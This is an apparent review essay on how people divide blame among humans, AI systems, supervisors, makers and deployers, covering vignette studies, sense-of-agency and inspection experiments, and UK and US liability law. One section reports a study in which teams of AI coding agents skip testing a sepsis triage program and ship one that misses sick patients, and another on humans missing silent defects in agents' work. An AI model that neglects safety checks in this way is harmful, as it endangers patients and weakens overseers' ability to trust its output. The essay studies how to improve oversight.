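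Participants in a study by Franklin and colleagues blamed machine drivers more than human drivers, even though they rated the situations as harder for machines and thought machines more likely to make a mistake. The researchers had expected a novel situation to be a better excuse for a machine than for a human, because machines react quickly but struggle with the unfamiliar. The results count against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard before they are willing to let them drive, but they did not test this.

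Reduced ability seems to excuse a driver much less than a difficult road does. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people with driving licences about Robyn, whose partially automated car had been driving itself for a long time. When the car met a situation it could not handle, it signalled Robyn to take over immediately, but she failed to, and it crashed. Each participant read one of five versions. In one, Robyn was watching the road. In the others, she was looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

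Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take over. But those who thought she was less able to avoid the crash did not hold her less responsible. Participants also judged her about equally whether she had chosen the distraction or her mind had wandered. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the manufacturer about 56 points lower than Robyn and the car about 65 points lower, and they rated neither higher when Robyn was less able to act.

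Beckers and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable, because long periods of supervision make almost anyone slow to take over. A simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, supports their factual claim. When partial automation reached its limits in a bend, none of the 32 drivers kept the car out of the oncoming lane. When the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist, 25 of them failed to override it, although the researchers had given half of the group a description of the system like one in a car manual.

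But the participants' judgment is easier to defend when Robyn was reading the news, because her responsibility could trace back to that choice. The criticism is stronger for the versions where her mind wandered, and strongest for the one where she was paying attention. Participants blamed the attentive Robyn less than the distracted one, but still far more than the car or its manufacturer.

Their written reasons help explain this. Many wrote that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to use it, or should have known what the manual required. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react. The story did not include what researchers know about supervising automation, and most of them had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. They might have judged Robyn differently after reading about the simulator.

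### Warnings and advice

Many agents only warn or advise, and leave the person to act. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tests whether people hold such an agent responsible at all. Its 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with the right of way. The driver's AI assistant is either off or gives a warning by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Some participants read that the cars crashed, and others that the driver avoided the crash. They rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

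When the cars crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the AI assistant had been on, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When there was no crash, switching the assistant on raised its rating by 137 points, to about the same level as the driver's. Participants therefore gave the assistant much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants described it as a tool in every version.

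The researchers then told 194 more people about a crash in a car whose warning system did not use AI. Participants did not hold this system responsible, whether it was on or off. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. That conclusion is convincing for the device but less so for the driver, whose responsibility rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was on. The researchers treat that fall as no effect because it was not significant in their main statistical model, but their confidence interval for the difference, 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. People may therefore hold a driver less responsible when any warning system is on, even one without AI.

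The word "responsible" may also have meant different things to different participants. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight senses of the word in a study of bail decisions. They used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where judges used a risk-assessment program called COMPAS. Each participant read the cases of eight defendants, four assessed by an AI and four by a human. In one experiment, with 200 people, the AI or human advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, with 194, the AI or human made the decision.

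Participants assigned humans more responsibility than AIs in four senses related to the job itself: having the task, having the authority, having the necessary skill and being obliged to see that things go right. They rated humans and AIs about equally on causing the outcome, deserving blame for it and owing compensation. Human decision-makers got more praise than AI ones, but human and AI advisers got about the same.

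So people can think that a job belongs to humans and still blame a machine that does it badly. However, participants didn't blame either humans or AIs much, and they rated blame and compensation lowest among the senses of responsibility for both. They endorsed answerability most strongly. They thought that an AI making the decision should have to justify it just as a human judge should, and expected only slightly less of an AI adviser than of a human one.

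These experiments do not show how people would divide blame between the judge and the program, because participants rated only the adviser or the decision-maker. They also do not show what would happen if the judge rejected good advice.

### Adding a supervisor

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 3,315 participants read about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The story described this agent as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants rated how responsible the agent was, along with others who might be liable, including its supervisor and manufacturer.

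Participants considered the supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the AI or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They assigned more responsibility to the agent and the other parties when the agent was autonomous. Lima and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people.

This division makes sense if supervising means having real control. But participants learned from the story only that a human supervised the agent, not how much that person could see or do. If the public reacts the same way to a real accident, a deployer could take some of the blame off the manufacturer by appointing a supervisor with very little power.

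The participants also wanted to punish the AIs and robots themselves, though less than they wanted to punish humans. They doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give victims retribution. Most opposed letting machines own assets, which machines would need to pay damages. People's wish to blame a machine may therefore be weak evidence of who they would want to pay the damages.

### Sharing a desk with an AI

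When a person and an AI make a decision together in office work, it may be impossible to tell which of them made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such cases, with 1,801 participants in total. Each used a story about a bank employee who processes loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation later finds that the team made a mistake, but nothing in the story shows which member made it.

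Some participants imagined being the employee, and others read about an employee called "Employee 1" or "Jo". They divided responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more responsibility for the employee.

| Participants | Whom they judged | The mistake | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Themselves | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
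| 602 | Employee 1 | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| (same experiment) | Employee 1 | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 296 | Themselves | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 601 | Jo | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| (same experiment) | Themselves | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The employee paired with an AI got 7 to 14 points more responsibility than the one paired with a person. (The paper gives the figure for falsified finances as both 64.6 and 65.6, which makes that difference 13 or 14 points.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave Jo, but the AI had a similar effect in both cases.

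Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility and explain it by perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to be to act independently. In the experiment with 602 people, participants rated the employee as considerably more autonomous than an AI partner, but only slightly more than a human one. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which having an AI partner raised the responsibility assigned to the employee.

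The researchers tested and rejected two other explanations. The first was that people take responsibility because an AI threatens their sense of being useful at work. Having an AI partner did not make participants feel more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people take responsibility because they think an AI lacks a mind. Participants did think so, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

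Autonomy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants rated autonomy only after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their earlier answer. The researchers did not vary how much freedom the AI had, and more than half of the effect remained after they accounted for autonomy.

The researchers also interpret the results as people accepting blame at a cost to themselves, but the measure does not fully support this. Participants divided 100 points between the employee and the AI, so those who thought a machine cannot be responsible would give the employee more, even if they did not think any worse of the employee. This also casts doubt on the researchers' view that an even split would have been correct. Participants could not assign responsibility to the bank's managers or to the company that supplied the AI, who may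 have been the best candidates.

The averages also don't show how much people disagreed. In the case of the falsified finances, they differed much more about an AI's share of the blame than about a human colleague's, with standard deviations of 22.7 and 10.8. When both teammates were human, most people stayed near the middle of the slider.

The researchers did not preregister the studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Doing so would have made it harder to report only the analyses that worked. Still, the effect appeared in all four experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All the stories were about bank lending, however, and the effect may not carry over to fires or operating theatres, where the mistake is often easier to trace.

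### Does a mind attract blame?

The bank experiments suggest that people do not divide responsibility by how much of a mind the AI has. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reached a different conclusion using cases in which the AI had no human teammate. These cases were based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got about 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

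In the second study, with 163 people, Joo tried to make one version of the AI seem more human by describing it as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated how much each party was at fault from 1 to 7, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The humanised AI got 3.0 and the plain one 2.4. The human parties got no less blame when the AI seemed human, and if anything got slightly more.

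In the third study, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame. The AI's share was 6% when it had no personal description and 10% when it was called Tony and described as liking to play the guitar. The company's share fell from 29% to 23% with the description. Both differences were only just significant in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant in the usual two-tailed test.

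Joo's studies give fairly good evidence that describing an AI as human-like shifts some blame to it, but weak evidence that this reduces the blame on the company. The company's share fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else. Even Tony, the AI described as human-like, got far less blame than any of the three human parties closest to the product. The largest share, about 30%, went to the management team that made the final decision on which videos were safe for children.

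A mind can also have the opposite effect when it is unclear who caused the failure. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 people played a game for real money with a human, a robot and a computer in turn. In each of ten rounds, both players chose whether to ask for more or give way. If only one asked, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything. The partner's choices were in a random order, and the researchers falsely told participants that people earned 500 yen on average, so everyone ended up disappointed.

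In the study by Kawai and colleagues, participants who credited the robot with more ability to think and plan were less inclined to see it as the cause of their poor result, while those who credited it with more feelings held it more responsible. The study found no significant difference in how much participants blamed the robot, the computer and the human. The sample was small and these links are correlations, but they suggest that seeming intelligent can reduce the blame a machine receives if people conclude that it probably did not make the mistake.

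### Why the results differ

The clearest pattern is that people blame a machine less when they can also blame someone else, such as a human who shares the driving, or the programmers and companies. Franklin and colleagues' participants could rate only the driver, and they blamed machines at least as much as humans. Lima and colleagues' participants in the bail experiments rated one adviser or decision-maker at a time and blamed humans and AIs about equally. This suggests that people readily blame a machine but usually prefer to blame a human when they can. Results for humans and machines acting alone are therefore a poor guide to how people will judge a human who supervises a machine.

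The preference disappears when only one party has made a mistake. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed a machine that steered into a pedestrian despite a human driver's correct choice. When both drivers had failed, the secondary driver did not consistently get more blame, so being the last to act mattered little in itself. But an emergency handover gives the human an obvious chance to make a mistake, as in Robyn's case. Observers then focus on the human's failure to take over and treat the machine's failure as background.

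Perceived mind and perceived autonomy may affect different decisions. People may be more likely to consider blaming an AI at all if it seems human, which would fit the small increases Joo found. When they divide responsibility within a team, they may care more about which member was free to act differently. No experiment has varied both perceived mind and perceived autonomy, so this is only one way to reconcile Joo's findings with those of Nyilasy and colleagues.

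The wording of the question matters too. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was and let participants interpret the word broadly. Many answered in terms of Robyn's duty to supervise. In the bail experiments, people distinguished humans from machines most clearly on duty and rated them similarly on cause and blame. Some of the apparent harsh blame for supervisors may therefore reflect the belief that supervising was their job. This can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and colleagues asked specifically about blame and cause and still found higher ratings for humans.

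Researchers could separate these effects by describing the same accident to every participant and varying one detail at a time. They would need to ask about cause, duty and blame separately, include the agent's maker and deployer among the parties to be judged, and let participants assign any amount to each party.

### What stories leave out

A vignette tells participants who did what, which is often the main thing people dispute after a real accident. Awad and colleagues describe the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Rumours quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence of this, but by then many people had presumably made up their minds. Participants in a vignette study don't have to judge a driver on a false rumour, or revise that judgment when an official report appears a year later.

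News reports also affect which mistakes people hear about. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a contributing factor in 28.7% of the reported crashes involving partly automated cars, compared with 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Drivers may be more distracted in partly automated cars, or journalists may find a distracted driver easier to identify than a software fault. Either way, the human's mistake is prominent in the story the public gets.

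People who judge a real accident also see photographs, grieving relatives and company statements, and they discuss it with others before they settle on a view. Awad and colleagues note that emotional details can distort judgments of blame, and that invented stories predict how people would judge others more reliably than what they would do themselves. This is a reason to trust the ratings of Robyn or Jo more than the ratings from participants who imagined being the bank employee. People who took 56% of the responsibility in an online survey did not risk losing a job or paying damages, and might have accepted much less if they had.

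## How responsible supervisors feel, and how hard they check

Some researchers have put people at the controls of a simulated aircraft, drone or inspection line rather than asking them to imagine a mistake. They asked participants how responsible they felt and, in some cases, counted what they missed. The results give deployers little reason to assume that people who feel responsible also check carefully.

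### Feeling that one is the cause

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. ("Agency" here has nothing to do with software agents.) A drone supervisor has this feeling when they press "land" and the drone comes down as expected. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), the dominant theory has been that the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens. A match produces a sense of agency and a mismatch weakens it. People who reach their goal also feel a strong sense of agency, even if the details did not go as predicted.

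People can feel more control than they have. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements because they had first heard instructions describing those movements. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) gives the example of gamblers, who bet more when they start the bet themselves.

Feeling morally responsible is different from having a sense of agency. The supervisor with the faulty map has a full sense of agency over the landing but may reasonably feel blameless. A supervisor who dozed off before a crash may feel guilty without any sense of having made the drone fall.

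### A delay that seems shorter

People asked how much control they felt may give the answer they think is expected, so many researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. If the drone starts to descend one second after the supervisor presses the button, the delay might seem like 0.9 seconds. Researchers usually take a greater shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

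Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied this measure to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, their own aircraft needed a new heading. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the new heading took effect and showed whether the danger had passed. Participants then estimated the delay. The computer took over one more step at each of four levels of automation:

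| Level | Who chooses the heading | Who sets it | Who presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The delay seemed longer to participants at each higher level of automation, so binding weakened. Their ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre also fell at each level. Participants at level 4 had no button press to time from and used a light and a sound instead, so the comparison with that level is not quite fair. But they pressed the same button at levels 1 to 3, and binding still weakened. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and preparing an action, as well as carrying it out, contribute to the sense of agency. If so, a supervisor who only confirms an agent's plans will feel less like the author of those plans than one who draws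 them up.

The effect did not appear at the shortest delay, and there is a more serious doubt about what binding measures. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* used virtual reality to match what participants saw and felt, and found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable an event is. Berberian's participants may have anticipated the result better when they set the heading themselves. Their ratings of causation support the original conclusion, but Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they feel the same in all.

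### Help that is good, bad or too good

Automation can also strengthen the sense of agency. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a game in which people moved a dot that responded after a delay. When a computer ignored their wrong commands and obeyed the right ones, they felt more in control, although they had less actual control. According to Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), moderate automation improves people's performance, and they take credit for the improvement. Above about 90% automation, performance keeps improving but the sense of agency falls, probably because people can no longer attribute the success to themselves.

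In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied whether a system was worse than, about as good as, or better than the people it assisted. They analysed data from 34 people who had to avoid a cloud of dots by pressing a left or right key. In some rounds the participant chose the key, and in others the system chose and the participant had to press it. The system displayed its confidence in half the rounds.

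When the system displayed its confidence, participants underestimated the delay after their key press by 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 121 milliseconds with the most reliable one. Without the display, reliability made no significant difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more mental effort into a task when they can see that the system is unreliable, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency. If so, supervisors may put in the least effort with a highly reliable agent, whose rare failures are already hard to catch.

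When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if the system chose the key than if the participant did, the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of control. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people rely on other cues when they lack information about the system's confidence, but the result also adds to the doubt about whether binding measures control.

Direct and indirect measures can also move in different directions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when bystanders might be harmed. The cadets worked either alone or with an AI that was aggressive or cautious. They said they felt less responsible with either AI than when they worked alone, and the AI's input influenced their decisions in morally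 difficult cases. An indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases than in the other cases. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't conflict, but they are a reason not to treat a measure of agency as a measure of felt responsibility.

### Six options, or only one

Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility directly in their drone experiment. Each emergency had six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. A simulated AI let one group of participants choose from all six and greyed out some for three other groups, leaving them four, two or one. In each of the first nine emergencies, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. Participants explained each choice in writing and then learned whether the drone had survived. After the tenth emergency, in which every action led to a crash, they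 rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

Participants with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The effect was large. Based on the published test statistic, the number of actions accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the ranked ratings. It is less clear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no difference between the groups in how they judged the AI, but its results section reports a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. Judgments of the AI's developer did not differ between the groups.

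The pattern differs from that of an earlier experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe, in which people's sense of agency was weakest with one option and grew as they had more. Perhaps each extra option adds to a feeling of control, while one alternative is enough to make people feel responsible. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so this is only a guess.

Only the group with one action made significantly more accurate decisions over the nine rounds. This was almost guaranteed, because that action was always right. More surprisingly, removing two or four wrong actions did not reliably help. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, suggests this is because the AI mainly removed options that few participants would have picked anyway. The researchers had kept the wrong actions that people chose most often in an earlier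 study. The group with six actions did about 15 percentage points worse than the group with two in the first round, but this gap had almost disappeared by the ninth.

### Safety, responsibility and token choices

Faas and colleagues see a dilemma. A deployer can make the drone safer by restricting what the supervisor can do, but this may undermine the supervisor's moral responsibility, which was one reason for having a supervisor.

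How serious the dilemma is depends on how good the AI is. If the AI always leaves the right action available, a supervisor with only one option loses responsibility but also adds nothing, so the deployer could let the drone act by itself. If the AI sometimes greys out the right action, the supervisor can't correct the mistake, so safety and responsibility both favour leaving a choice. The dilemma is most serious between these extremes, where the AI makes some mistakes but the supervisor would make more. A deployer could then grey out the options that look dangerous and let the supervisor restore them, though the experiment did not test this.

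Because two options were enough to make people feel responsible, a deployer might also be tempted to cheat by adding one useless alternative to the recommended action. The supervisor would then feel responsible and look responsible to others. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they say make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible. They interpret their results as showing that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

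The experiment's final round casts doubt on that interpretation. No action could save the drone in that round, yet participants with two, four or six actions still felt more responsible than those with one. They may have felt this way because they had real choices in the first nine rounds, or because the options in the final round looked real. In either case, a supervisor's feeling of responsibility is poor evidence that they had control. The low ratings in the one-action group more accurately reflected the participants' lack of control.

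In *Give Me a Choice*, participants with only one available action also felt less autonomous than the other groups, and the gap grew over the session. Their rating of how meaningful the work was fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between the start and the last round, while the other groups' ratings stayed level or rose slightly. This took about 40 minutes, much less than a supervisor's shift. Among people with a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions. But everyone received feedback after each round, so doing well may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than the reverse.

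Sharing responsibility with an AI can be reassuring. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, one participant felt safer making decisions because the AI shared responsibility for them. Other reactions were negative. Some people who oversaw an AI that graded students' tests felt useless, and then lazy or bored, while one group was troubled because a human had to be responsible for the grades.

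### Checking after a robot

The drone supervisors had to act when an alarm sounded, but many supervisors have to find mistakes themselves, often in work that is nearly always right. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people are worse at finding mistakes when a robot has checked the work first.

Researchers asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small window that brought each area into focus, which let the researchers record where they looked. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged, and the researchers supplied the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but 5 of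 the 24 defects in the last 80 were left unmarked.

| | Working alone | Working after the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each picture searched | About 90% | About 90% |
| Time per picture, first 80 pictures | About 19 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Time per picture, last 80 pictures | About 11 seconds | About 11 seconds |
| Found of the five defects the robot missed | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Both groups said they had worked hard, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task, with no significant differences between them. A manager who watched the students work or asked them about it would have had no reason to suspect that one group was missing more.

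Cymek and colleagues had expected social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well and when the members' work is redundant. All three conditions can apply to a person who checks boards after an almost perfect robot. However, the students did not search less, so the researchers suggest that the students reduced their mental effort and looked without seeing. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, most pilots likewise looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

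This would explain why reported effort can stay high while detection falls. People can remember moving the mouse and spending 90 minutes on the task, but they cannot remember a crack they did not notice. The students also received no feedback to correct their impression that they had done well.

The evidence for loafing is not strong. The difference in detection is significant in a one-tailed test but just misses the usual threshold in a two-tailed one. The groups also had different practice. Students who worked alone had been finding unmarked defects from the start, while those who followed the robot had seen 240 pictures with no unmarked defects. People are known to miss rare targets, whether or not they have a teammate. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of unmarked defects and tell only one group that a robot had checked first.

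Even if the loss is real, the robot was well worth having. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects, so they missed about 19. Students working with the robot missed fewer than two each, if they kept the robot's correct marks.

### Keeping the second check independent

Two inspectors who each catch 70% of defects together catch 91% if they work independently, because both miss a defect only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The benefit shrinks if the second inspector relies on the first. Cymek (2024) studied this with pairs of people who searched simulated X-ray images for a rare letter (*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*).

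When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither loafed. Together they found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%, though the pairs also raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, they spent less time searching than the first. These pairs still found more targets than single inspectors, and the second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than the first. A deployer could therefore hide an agent's marks until the person has searched, which takes longer but keeps the second check more independent. The partners in this study were human, so it is uncertain how well this would work with a robot.

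Another possibility is that people check harder after they see an agent fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which gave no obvious sign of a problem. Participants often missed a defect and remained highly confident, even after seeing the results of the previous round. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This suggests that the extra vigilance fades quickly, though the numbers are small.

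### When the teammates are all agents

A similar problem can arise without any people in the team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In the main task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

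In the teams, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They use the term to describe behaviour, without claiming that the agents feel anything. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed sick patients and try to fix it, although any of the nine agents could have done so. Each coder tended to work only on its own part.

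The researchers then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, and how much of the improvement remained after they accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remaining after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not significant) | 3 |
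| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a coder whose job was to make sure the whole program was safe, and who was allowed to change any part of it. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious within their own parts. Only the combination of the two worked reliably across the models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

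The explanation is plausible but less certain than the table suggests. Another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and judged whether they had tested, discovered or fixed anything. It had each program's performance results beforehand, which could have influenced its judgments, though it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The lead and document together still helped in this task, but for another model they closed only part of the gap.

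Cymek's students searched nearly everything but may have stopped paying attention, whereas the agents often did not run the necessary test at all. A named lead with the authority to make changes addresses the agents' problem directly, but would not necessarily make a tired inspector notice a crack. A deployer can read the agents' transcripts to find out whether any of them tested the program, but cannot tell from a record of an inspector's mouse movements what the inspector noticed. The deployer could instead plant known defects and count how many the inspector catches. Airports already do something similar, as Cymek notes, by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners examine.

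## How law divides liability between supervisor, deployer and maker

A court has to judge a supervisor after a real injury, using whatever records survive, and it draws on four legal ideas. Under negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, as when a drone supervisor reads the news while an alarm sounds. Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. Strict liability makes someone pay even if they were careful, and product liability often takes this form. Comparative fault divides responsibility for one injury among several parties, usually in percentages.

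These rules determine who pays for the harm, while criminal law determines whom the state punishes and requires stronger proof. The same accident can therefore lead to a criminal conviction for the supervisor and an order for the maker to pay damages.

### A driver who does not have to watch

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the clearest protection to a person at the controls. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a position to control a car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. This immunity covers only the way the car drives, so the user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a person who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

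The government may authorise a car only if it can travel safely, legally and "autonomously", which means that nobody is monitoring it to step in immediately. A car that needs watching does not qualify, so its driver gets no immunity. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because Uber relied on the driver to act in emergencies. The Act therefore gives little help to supervisors in the usual sense, whose job is to monitor a system and step in when needed.

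Responsibility for the driving moves to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must keep the car up to the standard and have the money to meet its obligations. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act requires officials to assume that nothing can be proved about the driver's mental state, so they don't have to establish knowledge or intent. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators to detect and respond to problems.

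One supervisory duty remains, which is to take over when the car asks. The Act sets out how this should work:

1. **The car demands a handover.** Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand, including people with disabilities.
2. **A transition period begins.** It must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car keeps driving safely in the meantime, and the immunity continues.
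3. **The period ends.** The car gives a second signal, and the person becomes liable for the driving.
4. **The car copes if nobody responds.** If it fails to do so safely and this leads to an offence, the person keeps the immunity.

A person who takes over in time also gets some protection from the car's earlier mistakes. If the car has already drifted towards oncoming traffic, the new driver commits an offence only if their own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver. Beckers and colleagues' participants judged Robyn, whose car told her to take over at once, much more harshly than this.

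However, the protection depends on evidence. Under the UK Act, defendants must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. A defendant who says that the car failed to cope need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence will often be data held by the company.

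British drivers cannot yet rely on any of this. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026), but as of June the immunity still had no start date. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government proposed that self-driving cars should match careful and competent human drivers, but it left the safety of handovers to other rules. It is still undecided how many seconds the person in the seat will have to take back control.

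### Benavides v. Tesla

American drivers of partly automated cars have no comparable immunity. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

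The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted before the trial, many of which count against McGee. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at that speed. He knew that the car would not stop for signs and that watching the road was his job.

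Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on this two-lane country road. In his three months with the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

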